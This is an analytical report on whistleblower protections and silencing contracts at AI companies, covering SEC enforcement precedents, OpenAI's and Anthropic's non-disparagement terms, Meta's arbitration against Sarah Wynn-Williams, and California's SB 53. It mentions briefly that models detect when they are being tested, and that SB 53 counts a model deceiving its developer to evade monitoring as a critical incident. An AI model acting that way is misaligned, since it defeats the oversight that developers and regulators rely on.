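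The investment firm D. E. Shaw had leverage over departing staff most comparable to OpenAI's. According to the SEC (2023), the firm required about 400 departing employees to sign releases affirming that they had filed no complaint with any government agency, and it withheld deferred pay "sometimes worth millions of dollars" from those who refused. OpenAI's release did not include that statement, but OpenAI used an equally large sum to get employees to sign. D. E. Shaw had also told new employees not to disclose confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for the SEC.

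D. E. Shaw tried to fix the problem in 2017 by emailing everyone at the firm that they could talk to regulators without giving notice. But it did not add this wording to its employment contracts until 2019 or to its releases until 2023, and the SEC charged it for the whole period. This weakens any defence OpenAI might base on its May 2024 memo, which also left signed contracts unchanged. OpenAI did, however, begin changing its standard paperwork at about the same time.

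The closest precedents on whistleblower awards are Monolith and Foot Locker. Monolith told departing employees that they kept the right to file charges with any agency and take part in its proceedings, "but not the right to recover money damages", according to the law firm Wiley in *Think Because You Are a Private Company the SEC Is Not Your Problem? Think Again*. The SEC treated the clause as a waiver of such awards. Foot Locker's agreements named the SEC among the agencies an employee could approach, which is clearer than anything in OpenAI's release. But they also made the employee give up "any award of monetary or other benefits" from the proceedings, and the SEC found that this alone broke the rule.

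| Case | Who signed | Penalty | Closest term in OpenAI's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR (2015) | Witnesses in internal investigations | $130,000 | Consent of the chief operating officer (paragraph 12) |
| Monolith Resources (2023) | Some departing employees | $225,000 | Waiver of monetary recovery (paragraph 5) |
| D. E. Shaw (2023) | New staff and about 400 departing employees | $10 million | Equity kept only in return for a signature (paragraph 1) |
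| J.P. Morgan Securities (2024) | Hundreds of customers | $18 million | Exception for obeying orders (paragraph 14) |
| Foot Locker (2026) | About 148 departing employees | $148,000 | Waiver of monetary recovery (paragraph 5) |

Based on the release alone, the SEC would have had a fair case against OpenAI over the waiver and a weaker one over consent and disparagement. OpenAI's waiver applied to claims pursued on the employee's behalf, while Foot Locker's applied to money from any proceeding. But the SEC judges a clause by whether it might discourage someone from reporting, so ambiguous wording counts against the company.

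The size of a fine is much harder to predict. D. E. Shaw's was more than twenty times the previous record under the rule, according to NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC's Enforcement*. Foot Locker paid exactly $1,000 for each agreement, which the law firm Debevoise thought might become a benchmark. If 500 people signed OpenAI's release, the same rate would give

500 × $1,000 = $500,000.

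Dividing D. E. Shaw's whole penalty by its 400 departing employees gives $25,000 each, or $12.5 million for 500 people. This rate is somewhat too high, because part of the penalty was for the contracts of new staff. OpenAI could easily have paid either $500,000 or $12.5 million, but the difference would have mattered more to the whistleblowers. They would have received nothing from a $500,000 penalty, which is below the $1 million threshold for an award, while a $12.5 million penalty could have brought them between $1.25 million and $3.75 million.

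The notice would have helped most former employees more than the fine. Monolith wrote to people who had signed its agreements that they could still collect whistleblower awards, and the SEC took this into account when it set the penalty. A similar letter from OpenAI would have reached people who missed the news in May 2024 and told them about a right that the release memo was not designed to explain.

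### Grassley's questions and the SEC's silence

Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for over a decade, took up the complaint in Congress. His staff spoke to OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July 2024 and asked for records. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman with three questions to answer by 15 August.

He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements, and asked for copies of the new versions. He asked how many times since the start of 2023 employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had agreed. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that period and how they had ended.

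The question about permission was the most revealing because any such requests would have indicated that staff believed they needed OpenAI's consent, whatever paragraph 5 allowed. An answer of zero would have been ambiguous, since employees might have known they were free to report, had nothing to report, or been unwilling to tell OpenAI that they wanted to.

In OpenAI's public reply, a spokesperson said the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with "any national, federal, state, or local government agency", according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees" in May. This went further than what OpenAI had told the former employees, which was that it would not enforce the provisions. It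 also conflicted with a letter that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had sent to another group of senators that week. In the letter, Kwon kept the exception for mutual agreements, as reported in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024).

A policy that protects reports to agencies is useful, but D. E. Shaw's experience suggests that it does not fix a contract that is worded differently. Grassley later introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

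The SEC would not confirm that it had received the complaint. *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) quotes a representative telling Business Insider that the agency does not comment on the "existence or nonexistence" of a possible submission. By early December 2026, no charge or settlement over OpenAI's agreements had become public. The SEC may never have opened an investigation, may have closed one quietly, or may still be working on one. Foot Locker's order came almost two years after the company removed the last of its offending clauses, so a long silence is not unusual, but two and a half years without public action makes a penalty look less likely.

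The change of administration also made action less likely. Under Gensler, the SEC regularly brought cases under the rule. After January 2025 it brought none until May 2026, when it acted against Foot Locker in the first such case under his successor, Paul Atkins, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). Troutman Pepper Locke took the case as a sign that whistleblower protection remained a priority. Debevoise wrote that the current Commission "may be less active" in this area, which better fits a record of one small penalty in sixteen months.

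The legal standard has not softened, however. According to Freshfields' *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026), the SEC pays fewer awards and pursues fewer cases but still treats any private interference with its whistleblower incentives as a violation, even without proof of harm. These cases take little investigation because the contract itself is the evidence. An AI company that still uses a waiver like Foot Locker's is therefore taking a real risk, although the SEC may never investigate.

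### When an AI danger becomes a securities matter

Suppose an AI company tells prospective investors that it never launches a model before it finishes testing whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. An engineer knows that managers launched the latest model with those tests half done. The company may have misled investors, who may care a great deal about this because a disaster could bring lawsuits or a government ban. The engineer can report this to the SEC, and the company cannot lawfully use her confidentiality agreement to stop her. This is true even if she turns out to be wrong about the law, because the rule protects reports of possible violations.

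At a second company, managers launch an equally dangerous model with the same tests half done, but this company has told investors plainly that it sometimes launches before testing is complete. The engineer's report would probably fall outside the rule, because nobody has misled an investor and the SEC has no authority over how long a company tests its models.

In his letter to Altman, Grassley cites a case in which this difference would matter. The Washington Post had reported that OpenAI's safety team rushed its tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to meet the company's own launch date, and that employees described the process as "squeezed". Rushed testing is not in itself securities fraud, so whether this was a matter for the SEC depended largely on what OpenAI had told its investors about testing.

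This protects employees most at companies that make the most specific promises to investors, because a company that promises nothing about safety gives its staff much less to report. Kohn has recommended an anonymous complaint to the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission as the safest way to report AI safety concerns. That is good advice for employees whose company has made specific safety promises, but those whose company has made none would need an official with power over AI safety itself.

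Rule 21F-17 protects direct communication with the SEC's staff, so neither engineer could rely on it if she went to a newspaper. The usual remedy is to add a sentence to the contract allowing such communication. Even if the whistleblowers had won on every point, OpenAI could have added that sentence to paragraph 14 and kept the rest of its lifelong ban on disparagement. Former employees became free to criticise OpenAI in public because the company itself backed down in May 2024.

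Whistleblowers who go to the press first can also lose out on an SEC award. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to pay a man who had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme, Law360 reported in *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*. He had given the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way.

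## Anthropic's severance clauses and the labs' written promises

Around the time OpenAI's whistleblowers wrote to the SEC, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, alleged there that Anthropic had also been using secret non-disparagement agreements. He said the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. Anthropic soon acknowledged that its severance agreements had routinely included non-disparagement terms. That October, it added a promise about such terms to its main safety policy.

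### What departing staff had signed

Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who signed the Right to Warn letter, had previously worked at Anthropic for six months. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, he confirmed that he had signed a "concealed non-disparagement" when he left in mid-2022. He received cash for signing and had no equity that Anthropic could have threatened. Looking back, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing.

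Nanda was probably sincere when he said in June 2024 that he had nothing to warn about at his former employers. But he had promised Anthropic not to criticise it or reveal that promise, so readers could not tell how far to trust his reassurance.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied to Habryka on the forum (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). He wrote that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company had come to think that using them routinely conflicted with its mission, and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June.

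He told people who had already signed that they were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the clause if they wanted to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic. Like OpenAI, Anthropic made an exception for mutual agreements, which it said it would continue to honour.

McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether a signer could mention the clause. Habryka called this false. Nanda replied that his agreement had been "very explicit" that he could not discuss its existence or terms, although he thought McCandlish might not have known this. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was "not claiming" it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. Habryka wanted a plainer admission, but it is hard to read the reply as anything but an admission that Anthropic had offered one.

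These replies did not settle whether Anthropic would still enforce old clauses against criticism unrelated to safety. Nanda asked for a release, and Anthropic freed him from both the non-disparagement and confidentiality terms. He encouraged others to ask too. Asking works best for people on good terms with the company. To get a release, a former employee planning a harsh article about how Anthropic treats its customers would have to alert the company before publishing it.

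### Severance pay instead of vested equity

OpenAI had asked everyone who left with vested equity to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Anthropic probably asked a smaller share of its departing employees, because companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, and at least one person who left Anthropic in mid-2023 said he had received no such agreement. McCandlish gave no numbers. The employment contracts outside the United States drew less attention in the discussion, but they may have been harder to refuse, since a new recruit who objected to the clause risked losing the job.

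Departing Anthropic employees who refused to sign lost severance they had not yet earned. A startup founder in the LessWrong discussion said severance is usually a few weeks' or months' salary. Anthropic's terms were much fairer in this respect than OpenAI's, where departing employees believed they could lose equity they had already earned. Anthropic's terms may also have been easier to enforce because, unlike OpenAI, it gave people something new in return for their silence.

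The founder also defended the clauses as ordinary boilerplate. Both severance templates they had received for their own startup, one from an investor and one from a law firm, contained a non-disparagement clause and a term keeping the agreement confidential. They said that a dismissed employee may have a distorted picture of what happened, that the company often can't reply without revealing facts about other staff, and that it wants to keep the size of the payment secret so the next person to leave doesn't demand the same. This plausibly explains how the terms got into Anthropic's paperwork, but it doesn't justify hiding the non-disparagement clause. A company can keep the amount secret and still let people say that they have agreed not to criticise the company.

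Anthropic's severance terms may also have broken federal labour law. After the *McLaren Macomb* decision of February 2023, an employer could not lawfully offer non-supervisory staff severance on terms as broad as those used by the hospital in that case. Anthropic only began removing its terms in June 2024. If they were as broad as the hospital's, it broke the law each time it offered them to a non-supervisory American employee during those sixteen months. Nobody appears to have published the terms, so outsiders cannot check.

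Anthropic was also slow to disclose its own clauses. It did so only after Habryka's allegation, though it could have done so in May, when journalists and former employees were trying to work out whose silence was voluntary. It began changing its agreements nine days after OpenAI's release memo, which suggests that the scandal at OpenAI prompted the review. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company of backing off only after the public criticism of OpenAI.

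### The promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's published plan for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic added the promise on employee agreements in the second version, which took effect on 15 October 2024. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current.

In that version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms on current staff, former staff or job applicants in any way that "could impede or discourage them" from speaking publicly about safety at the company. Any non-disparagement clause it offers "will not preclude raising safety concerns", and the signer may disclose that the clause exists.

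Anthropic has promised only a safety exception to its non-disparagement clauses. Within the limits of employment law, it could still pay a departing manager never to criticise its pricing, its chief executive's judgement or the way it treats staff.

The exception is valuable because it covers public statements, which most whistleblower laws do not protect. An Anthropic employee could take a safety concern to a newspaper without breaking a non-disparagement clause. The promise nearly matches the Right to Warn letter's principle on criticism, but it does not mention vested equity.

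But the paragraph does not define a safety concern. A claim that Anthropic launched a model before finishing its tests clearly counts. It is less clear whether the term covers an accusation that the company lobbied against a safety law, or that a manager sidelined a colleague who kept objecting to a launch. An employee could argue that a clause that leaves her unsure what she may say does "discourage" her, and so breaks the promise. That reading is reasonable, but she would take a risk by relying on it. Anthropic could remove most of the doubt by adopting a definition as broad as the one in OpenAI's policy.

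Anthropic promises only that people may disclose the "existence" of a clause. A former employee could tell a journalist that she had signed one but might not be allowed to show it to him, in which case he could not check how wide its safety exception was. This is still a large improvement on the agreement Nanda signed. People with old contracts are less clearly protected, because the promise concerns what Anthropic will "impose" or "offer". McCandlish's comments on LessWrong give them a clearer assurance, and a personal release like Nanda's is better than either.

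The promise also does not change confidentiality agreements, which can limit the checks Anthropic expects staff to make on its public statements. The company publishes regular Risk Reports on its models, with some passages removed to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety. It gives the full text to at least 200 employees and notes that they can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. An employee who discovered that the public report omitted a failed test could say publicly that the report was misleading, but she probably could not say what was missing. Anthropic could then reply that it had removed only sensitive details.

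### Who could enforce it

An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken the promise can report it, anonymously if she wishes, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. She can also go to an executive who does not report to that officer. If her complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect her from retaliation and update the board on the reports every quarter.

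In mid-2024 the officer was McCandlish himself, and the alternative was Daniela Amodei, a board member and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Commenters on LessWrong wanted someone more independent, and an Anthropic employee agreed to suggest it. Anthropic has since expanded the channels in a revised reporting policy, published in March 2026, and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

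All the recipients named in the scaling policy are still Anthropic executives or directors. An outside reviewer also checks about once a year whether the company has followed the policy's main procedural commitments, which may or may not include this one.

A court might give the promise some force. If Anthropic sued a former employee over a safety warning, she could argue that she had relied on its published policy, much as OpenAI's former staff could have relied on the May 2024 memo. It would be harder for her to sue Anthropic just for offering her a clause that broke the promise, since she would struggle to show that the policy was a contract with her or that the offer had harmed her.

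### What the other labs have put in writing

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lets current staff report to any outside authority, and it is clearer about reports to the government than Anthropic's scaling policy is. But it doesn't give staff general permission to talk to the media, and it mostly leaves out former employees.

OpenAI gave up most of its non-disparagement clauses separately, in its statements and memo of May 2024. The statements and memo covered criticism on any subject, so they were broader than Anthropic's exception for safety, but they were one-off messages, and some were weakly worded. Anthropic's narrower promise is easier to rely on because it applies to future agreements and anyone can look up the current wording.

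Meta has a written whistleblowing policy, but it has enforced a non-disparagement clause against a former employee, so it has not renounced such clauses. Google has given its British staff an assurance about a lifetime clause in their contracts. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have made no publicly known company-wide promise to protect public criticism about safety from non-disparagement clauses. A researcher weighing job offers from those three would have to read the contracts and ask what she would have to sign on leaving.

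### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly criticized both it and his previous employer, OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first".

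No published account describes what Coxon signed when he left either company. He may have had a severance agreement with an exception for safety, or no severance agreement, which would be unsurprising for someone who resigned after four months. So his case can't show that Anthropic's promise made any difference.

Coxon also lost equity that had not yet vested, whereas OpenAI's exit agreement put vested equity at risk. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he resigned two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested. He would have lost it even if he had said nothing, and he told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which his post could have put at risk under the exit terms that OpenAI used until 2024.

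Coxon's warning was mostly opinion and prediction. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure would "skip steps in the oversight process". His most concrete remark was that models detect when people are testing them, a problem AI companies already discuss in public. A non-disparagement clause could have forbidden nearly all of this, while an ordinary confidentiality agreement probably forbade very little of it. We can therefore learn little from his resignation about what would happen to someone who published internal evidence.

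The reaction of people who still worked at Anthropic is more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly agreed with Coxon that staff believe AI could kill everyone. Nolan reported that Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, made similar points in a personal capacity. Both are senior, and Anthropic's leaders also speak openly about extinction, so a junior engineer accusing a named executive might get a different reception. But Hubinger directly criticized his own employer by saying it had no plan, and he evidently felt able to do so under his own name.

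### A promise that Anthropic can amend

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the scaling policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. Employees have no vote. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so staff might get no advance warning.

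Anthropic uses this power often. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the first removed a much more prominent commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing the whole document as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Less than a year later, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

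*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum giving its author's personal view of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that admitting a constraint is better than keeping a commitment the company won't follow in practice, but raises the concern that other labs will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

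The reason for dropping the pause doesn't apply to the promise on non-disparagement, which survived the February rewrite. Pausing could make Anthropic fall behind its rivals, while letting former staff criticise its safety record does it little harm, and no more if rivals refuse to do the same. The greater danger is that Anthropic will regret the promise when a particular critic does real damage. In September it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan, and at that size even a small fall in confidence would cost investors billions.

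Anthropic would at least have to make such a change in public, which would be embarrassing if a prominent employee had just resigned. A new policy could not remove a safety exception from an agreement someone had already signed. Anyone negotiating severance with Anthropic now should therefore ask it to include the policy's wording on safety concerns in the agreement itself and to let them show the clause to others.

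## How clauses are enforced: an arbitration at Meta and a dismissal at OpenAI

Nobody has reported OpenAI or Anthropic taking a former employee to court or arbitration for criticising the company. Meta took Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy, to arbitration in March 2025, when she published a memoir critical of the company. OpenAI enforced a duty of confidentiality in April 2024 by dismissing Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it accused of leaking.

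### The agreement Wynn-Williams signed

Wynn-Williams was a policy specialist, not an AI researcher. Facebook, as Meta was then called, hired her in 2011 and fired her in August 2017. She signed a severance agreement two weeks later. Her book, *Careless People*, accuses executives of sexual harassment and the company of working with the Chinese government on censorship.

Wynn-Williams (2026) quotes the main terms in *Complaint*, her later lawsuit against Meta. She promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about the company, its staff, its products or her departure. The word "critical" leaves less room for the narrow reading that some OpenAI signatories gave to "disparaging". An exception let her express opinions in later jobs if they were "not disparaging". The company promised in return not to disparage her, and both sides agreed to send disputes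 to the American Arbitration Association, a private body.

Meta says she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. She says she had no real choice. Signing let her keep her health cover while still dealing with life-threatening complications from childbirth. It also let her claim back more than $300,000 she had spent on executives' hotels and other business costs, most of which she says Meta never repaid. The company already owed her those expenses, but the payout was new money. That makes her promise harder to challenge than the one OpenAI obtained in return for equity people had already earned.

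### From filing to order in five days

The publisher, Macmillan, announced the book on 5 March 2025. Meta's lawyers wrote to Macmillan the next day to warn of possible defamation, but Meta never brought a defamation claim. On 7 March it instead filed for arbitration, accusing Wynn-Williams of breaking her contract.

Because Meta brought a contract claim, it needed to show only that she had promised not to criticise the company and had then criticised it. The arbitrator did not have to decide whether the book was accurate. In a defamation case, Meta would have had to prove to a court that particular statements were false, and American courts very rarely ban a publication before trial.

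The association appointed an emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, who held a hearing on 11 March, the day the book came out in the United States. Macmillan attended and argued that the agreement did not bind it, but Wynn-Williams was absent (Insurance Journal, 2025). She alleges that Meta sent notice only to a defunct email address from its old records, then sent the result to her working address.

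An emergency arbitrator decides what should happen until a full hearing. Gowen found that Meta was likely to succeed and would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order, according to The Washington Times (2025). On 12 March he ordered Wynn-Williams to stop disparaging Meta, stop promoting the book and, as far as she could, halt its publication and retract her earlier criticism. The order applied "regardless of whether Ms. Wynn-Williams believes her statements are true or false". It did not bind Macmillan, which kept selling the book, and *Careless People* became a bestseller.

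Meta has overstated the order. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the ruling affirmed that the "false and defamatory" book should never have been published, but Gowen had not decided whether anything in it was false. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Meta said an arbitrator had "already ruled" that the book broke her agreement, when he had found only that Meta would probably be able to prove it.

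Meta says that she broke a promise she made in return for a large payment, that the book is "divorced from reality", and that she is using the legal process to sell copies. Stone also said Facebook had fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior". She considers such remarks a breach of the company's own promise not to disparage her, and says the order prevented her from answering them.

### Why the order is hard to escape

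Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a judge can set aside an arbitrator's decision on grounds such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding his powers, but normally not just because the arbitrator misread the law or the facts. Wynn-Williams argues that Gowen exceeded his powers by imposing a restraint on speech that the First Amendment would forbid a court to impose. Meta's best reply is that the First Amendment limits the government, and this restraint comes from a private contract she agreed to.

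Interim orders can also last a long time. Gowen refused to lift his on 31 March 2025, and the two sides then paused the case to try mediation. A second arbitrator later took over and scheduled the full hearing for October 2026, nineteen months after the order.

Meanwhile, the possible bill kept growing. Meta is claiming $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement, as liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance so that the company need not prove what each remark cost it. At that rate, sixteen breaches would come to

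16 × $50,000 = $800,000,

which is more than the whole payout. A memoir could easily contain more than sixteen critical remarks, so a great deal depends on how the arbitrator counts them. Meta also wants other damages and her income from the book, plus $1,500 for each breach of the interim order.

That order forbids "promoting" the book without defining the word, so it is difficult to tell what would breach it. In March 2026 Meta sought sanctions over British events where Wynn-Williams says she discussed subjects such as AI and digital warfare without mentioning the company. The following month, the arbitrator told her she would probably breach the order by appearing anywhere she should know her presence would encourage sales. At the Hay Festival in Wales on 31 May, she sat on a panel without speaking. Meta sought sanctions over that too, partly because the other panellists were critics of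 Meta and the controversy had allegedly sold books.

The clause the author signed covered comments, and she had made none, though Meta had a point that an author sitting silently on stage attracts publicity. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an essay in which she describes rehearsing her sentences: "You worry which word will produce the next legal letter."

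### Testimony to the Senate

When Gowen refused to lift the order, he suggested that Wynn-Williams could not talk informally with American or European legislators, because the legislators might repeat the book's claims in public. Nine days later, on 9 April 2025, she testified to a Senate subcommittee examining Meta's foreign dealings and what it had told Congress about them. Meta declined to tell a reporter whether it would seek sanctions over her testimony. The sanctions requests described in her complaint concern public events.

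A formal hearing therefore let her repeat her allegations, but few AI employees will ever be invited to one. Committees often learn whom to invite through informal conversations with their staff, and Gowen thought she could not have those conversations.

### The challenge in federal court

Wynn-Williams sued Meta in California on 25 June 2026. She asked the court to cancel the interim order, declare the non-disparagement and arbitration clauses unenforceable, and let her speak while the case continued, according to her lawyers' statement, *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (Selendy Gay, 2026).

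An AI employee would have difficulty reusing several of her arguments. She invokes SB 331, California's Silenced No More Act, but it took effect only in 2022, and her agreement dates from 2017. She also relies on a 2022 law that lets people alleging sexual harassment avoid arbitration clauses they agreed to before the dispute. Meta could answer that she signed after the alleged harassment. Even if she wins on that point, that law would not help a researcher complaining about a dangerous model.

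Her labour-law argument could help more people, because it depends on how broad the clause is. But to use it she must show that she was not a supervisor, so her complaint describes at length how little power she had over hiring, despite her title.

She also says that she relied on Meta's public statements when she decided to publish. In 2022 Meta told shareholders that it did not require staff to sign "employment agreements" with non-disparagement clauses that would stop them discussing workplace conduct. Meta was responding to a shareholder proposal that she had helped to organise. Meta can reply that a severance agreement is not an employment agreement, and that describing its current practice did not release anyone from an old contract. A judge might still side with her, but a signed release would put her in a much stronger position.

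At a hearing in August, Meta's lawyers argued that she had agreed to arbitration when she accepted the payout, Law360 reported. By early December 2026, neither a decision from that court nor a result from the October arbitration hearing was public. The interim order was still in force in late November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

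### The Orwell lecture

Wynn-Williams gave the annual Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November 2026, as described in Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*. She said she could not discuss her own case and talked instead in general about contracts that silence people, including those who work on AI.

She argued that parliaments, the press and the law are outside the companies, while "the people who know are on the inside". She said the technology industry had "learned to buy silence by contract", and that the public was relying on the people the industry had silenced to warn about its most dangerous product. She welcomed the British government's plan to restrict NDAs but asked ministers to make it retrospective, to free people who had already signed.

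Her case supports that request, since California changed its law more than four years after she signed. It is weaker evidence about confidentiality agreements, which she grouped with other contracts of silence, because Meta stopped her with a non-disparagement clause. She also said courts enforce these contracts, but in her case a private arbitrator had done so, and a court was her best hope of ending the restriction.

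### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had accused both of leaking, but that it was unclear what they had leaked. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK.

Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, gave his account in a podcast interview that June. He said that in 2023 he had written a "brainstorming document" about the safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. "That's the leak," he said, as quoted by NDTV. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, OpenAI alleged that the document contained sensitive information, and Aschenbrenner denies this.

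He said that the board had "hassled leadership about security" after reading the security memo for which he had received an official warning, and that OpenAI told him explicitly when it fired him that the memo was a major reason. OpenAI disputes this.

Both sides agree that he sent a document to outsiders. They disagree about whether it was sensitive and whether OpenAI would have dismissed him for it if he had never written to the board. If he did receive the warning he describes, the memo had probably already damaged his position. Nobody appears to have published the document he shared, so the public cannot judge how sensitive it was.

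OpenAI could have had a good reason to object even if sharing the document did no harm. A plan for future safety measures may reveal what a company expects to build and when, and a company can't let every researcher decide alone which outsiders may read it. But researchers who never show such plans to outsiders may miss mistakes that their colleagues also missed.

OpenAI did not have to prove its accusation to a judge or an arbitrator. Most American employment is "at will", meaning a company can dismiss someone at any time for any reason that is not illegal. OpenAI could investigate the alleged leak, decide the employee was responsible and dismiss him, all in private. If he thought the real reason was illegal, it was up to him to sue.

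He would then have had to show that California's whistleblower law protected the memo, which would have been difficult because poor security may be legal. If the memo qualified and he could show that it contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. The company would presumably have pointed to the document he sent outside it.

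Two months after OpenAI dismissed him, Aschenbrenner published a widely read essay about the future of AI, which became the investment thesis for his hedge fund (Fortune, 2025). Other employees have more to lose from being fired. When Facebook fired Wynn-Williams, she lost 13,167 unvested share units, worth about $8 million at the price her lawyers used in 2026, and her immigration status depended on her job.

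### Which reforms would have helped

Reforming non-disparagement terms could have helped Wynn-Williams, whom Meta punished for criticizing the company after she left. It would not have protected Aschenbrenner, because OpenAI punished him for disclosing information while he still worked there.

Some of the changes AI companies have made would not have helped her either. OpenAI's May 2024 release memo excluded mutual agreements like hers, and Anthropic made the same exception. A safety exception like Anthropic's might have covered her claims about harm to teenagers, but probably not her claims about sexual harassment. California's protection for people who disclose unlawful conduct at work would have covered the harassment claims if it had applied to older contracts.

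She needed a release that covered old and mutual agreements. Even then, Meta might have accused her of revealing confidential information, since her allegations draw on internal documents. Some federal bills would ban forced arbitration for whistleblowers. Such a ban would also have helped her if it covered claims brought by the employer, because Meta would then have had to ask a judge to silence an author before trial.

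Aschenbrenner needed protection for reporting a serious danger to the board, even if no one had broken the law. That would have covered his memo, but OpenAI could still have dismissed him over the document if it could show that it would have done so without the memo. Two months after his dismissal, the Right to Warn letter proposed an independent expert body outside the company that employees could approach in confidence. But the signatories designed it to receive warnings, and he had wanted comments on a draft.

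## California's SB 53 and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

When OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, neither California nor federal law clearly protected AI employees who reported a serious danger that broke no law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now protects some of those reports. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill pending in the US Senate, would protect far more people. Both measures limit how far a company's contracts can stop employees from talking to officials, but neither would help an employee who talked to a newspaper.

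### Which contracts SB 53 forbids

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it also adds a chapter on whistleblowers to the Labor Code. Under section 1107.1, a developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" any contract, rule or policy that would stop a covered employee from reporting certain dangers and violations to certain people. The developer also may not retaliate against the employee for reporting them.

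The words "enter into" mean that a company breaks the law as soon as it signs such a contract, even if it never enforces it. The word "enforce" extends the ban to contracts signed before 2026, so a company can't use a confidentiality agreement from 2019 to punish a protected report.

The law still allows a contract to require lifelong silence towards the public, as long as the contract lets the employee report to the people the law lists. OpenAI's old exit agreement already let departing staff give information to any state or federal agency, so OpenAI might have needed to change very little of it to comply.

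### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53's whistleblower chapter applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include catastrophic harm, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and the theft of a model that leads to death, injury or property damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

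SB 53 clearly covers a researcher who tests whether models can help someone make biological weapons. It probably doesn't cover an engineer who trains the same model and notices the same danger by accident, or a product manager who hears about it in a launch meeting. The law's definition of a covered employee also leaves out contractors and doesn't mention former employees. The omission of former employees matters for exit agreements because a company could argue that someone who has left is no longer "responsible" for anything.

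One argument for the narrow definition is that people who work on these risks are less likely to misread a test result. But the definition also gives the company some control over who is protected, because managers decide each person's responsibilities.

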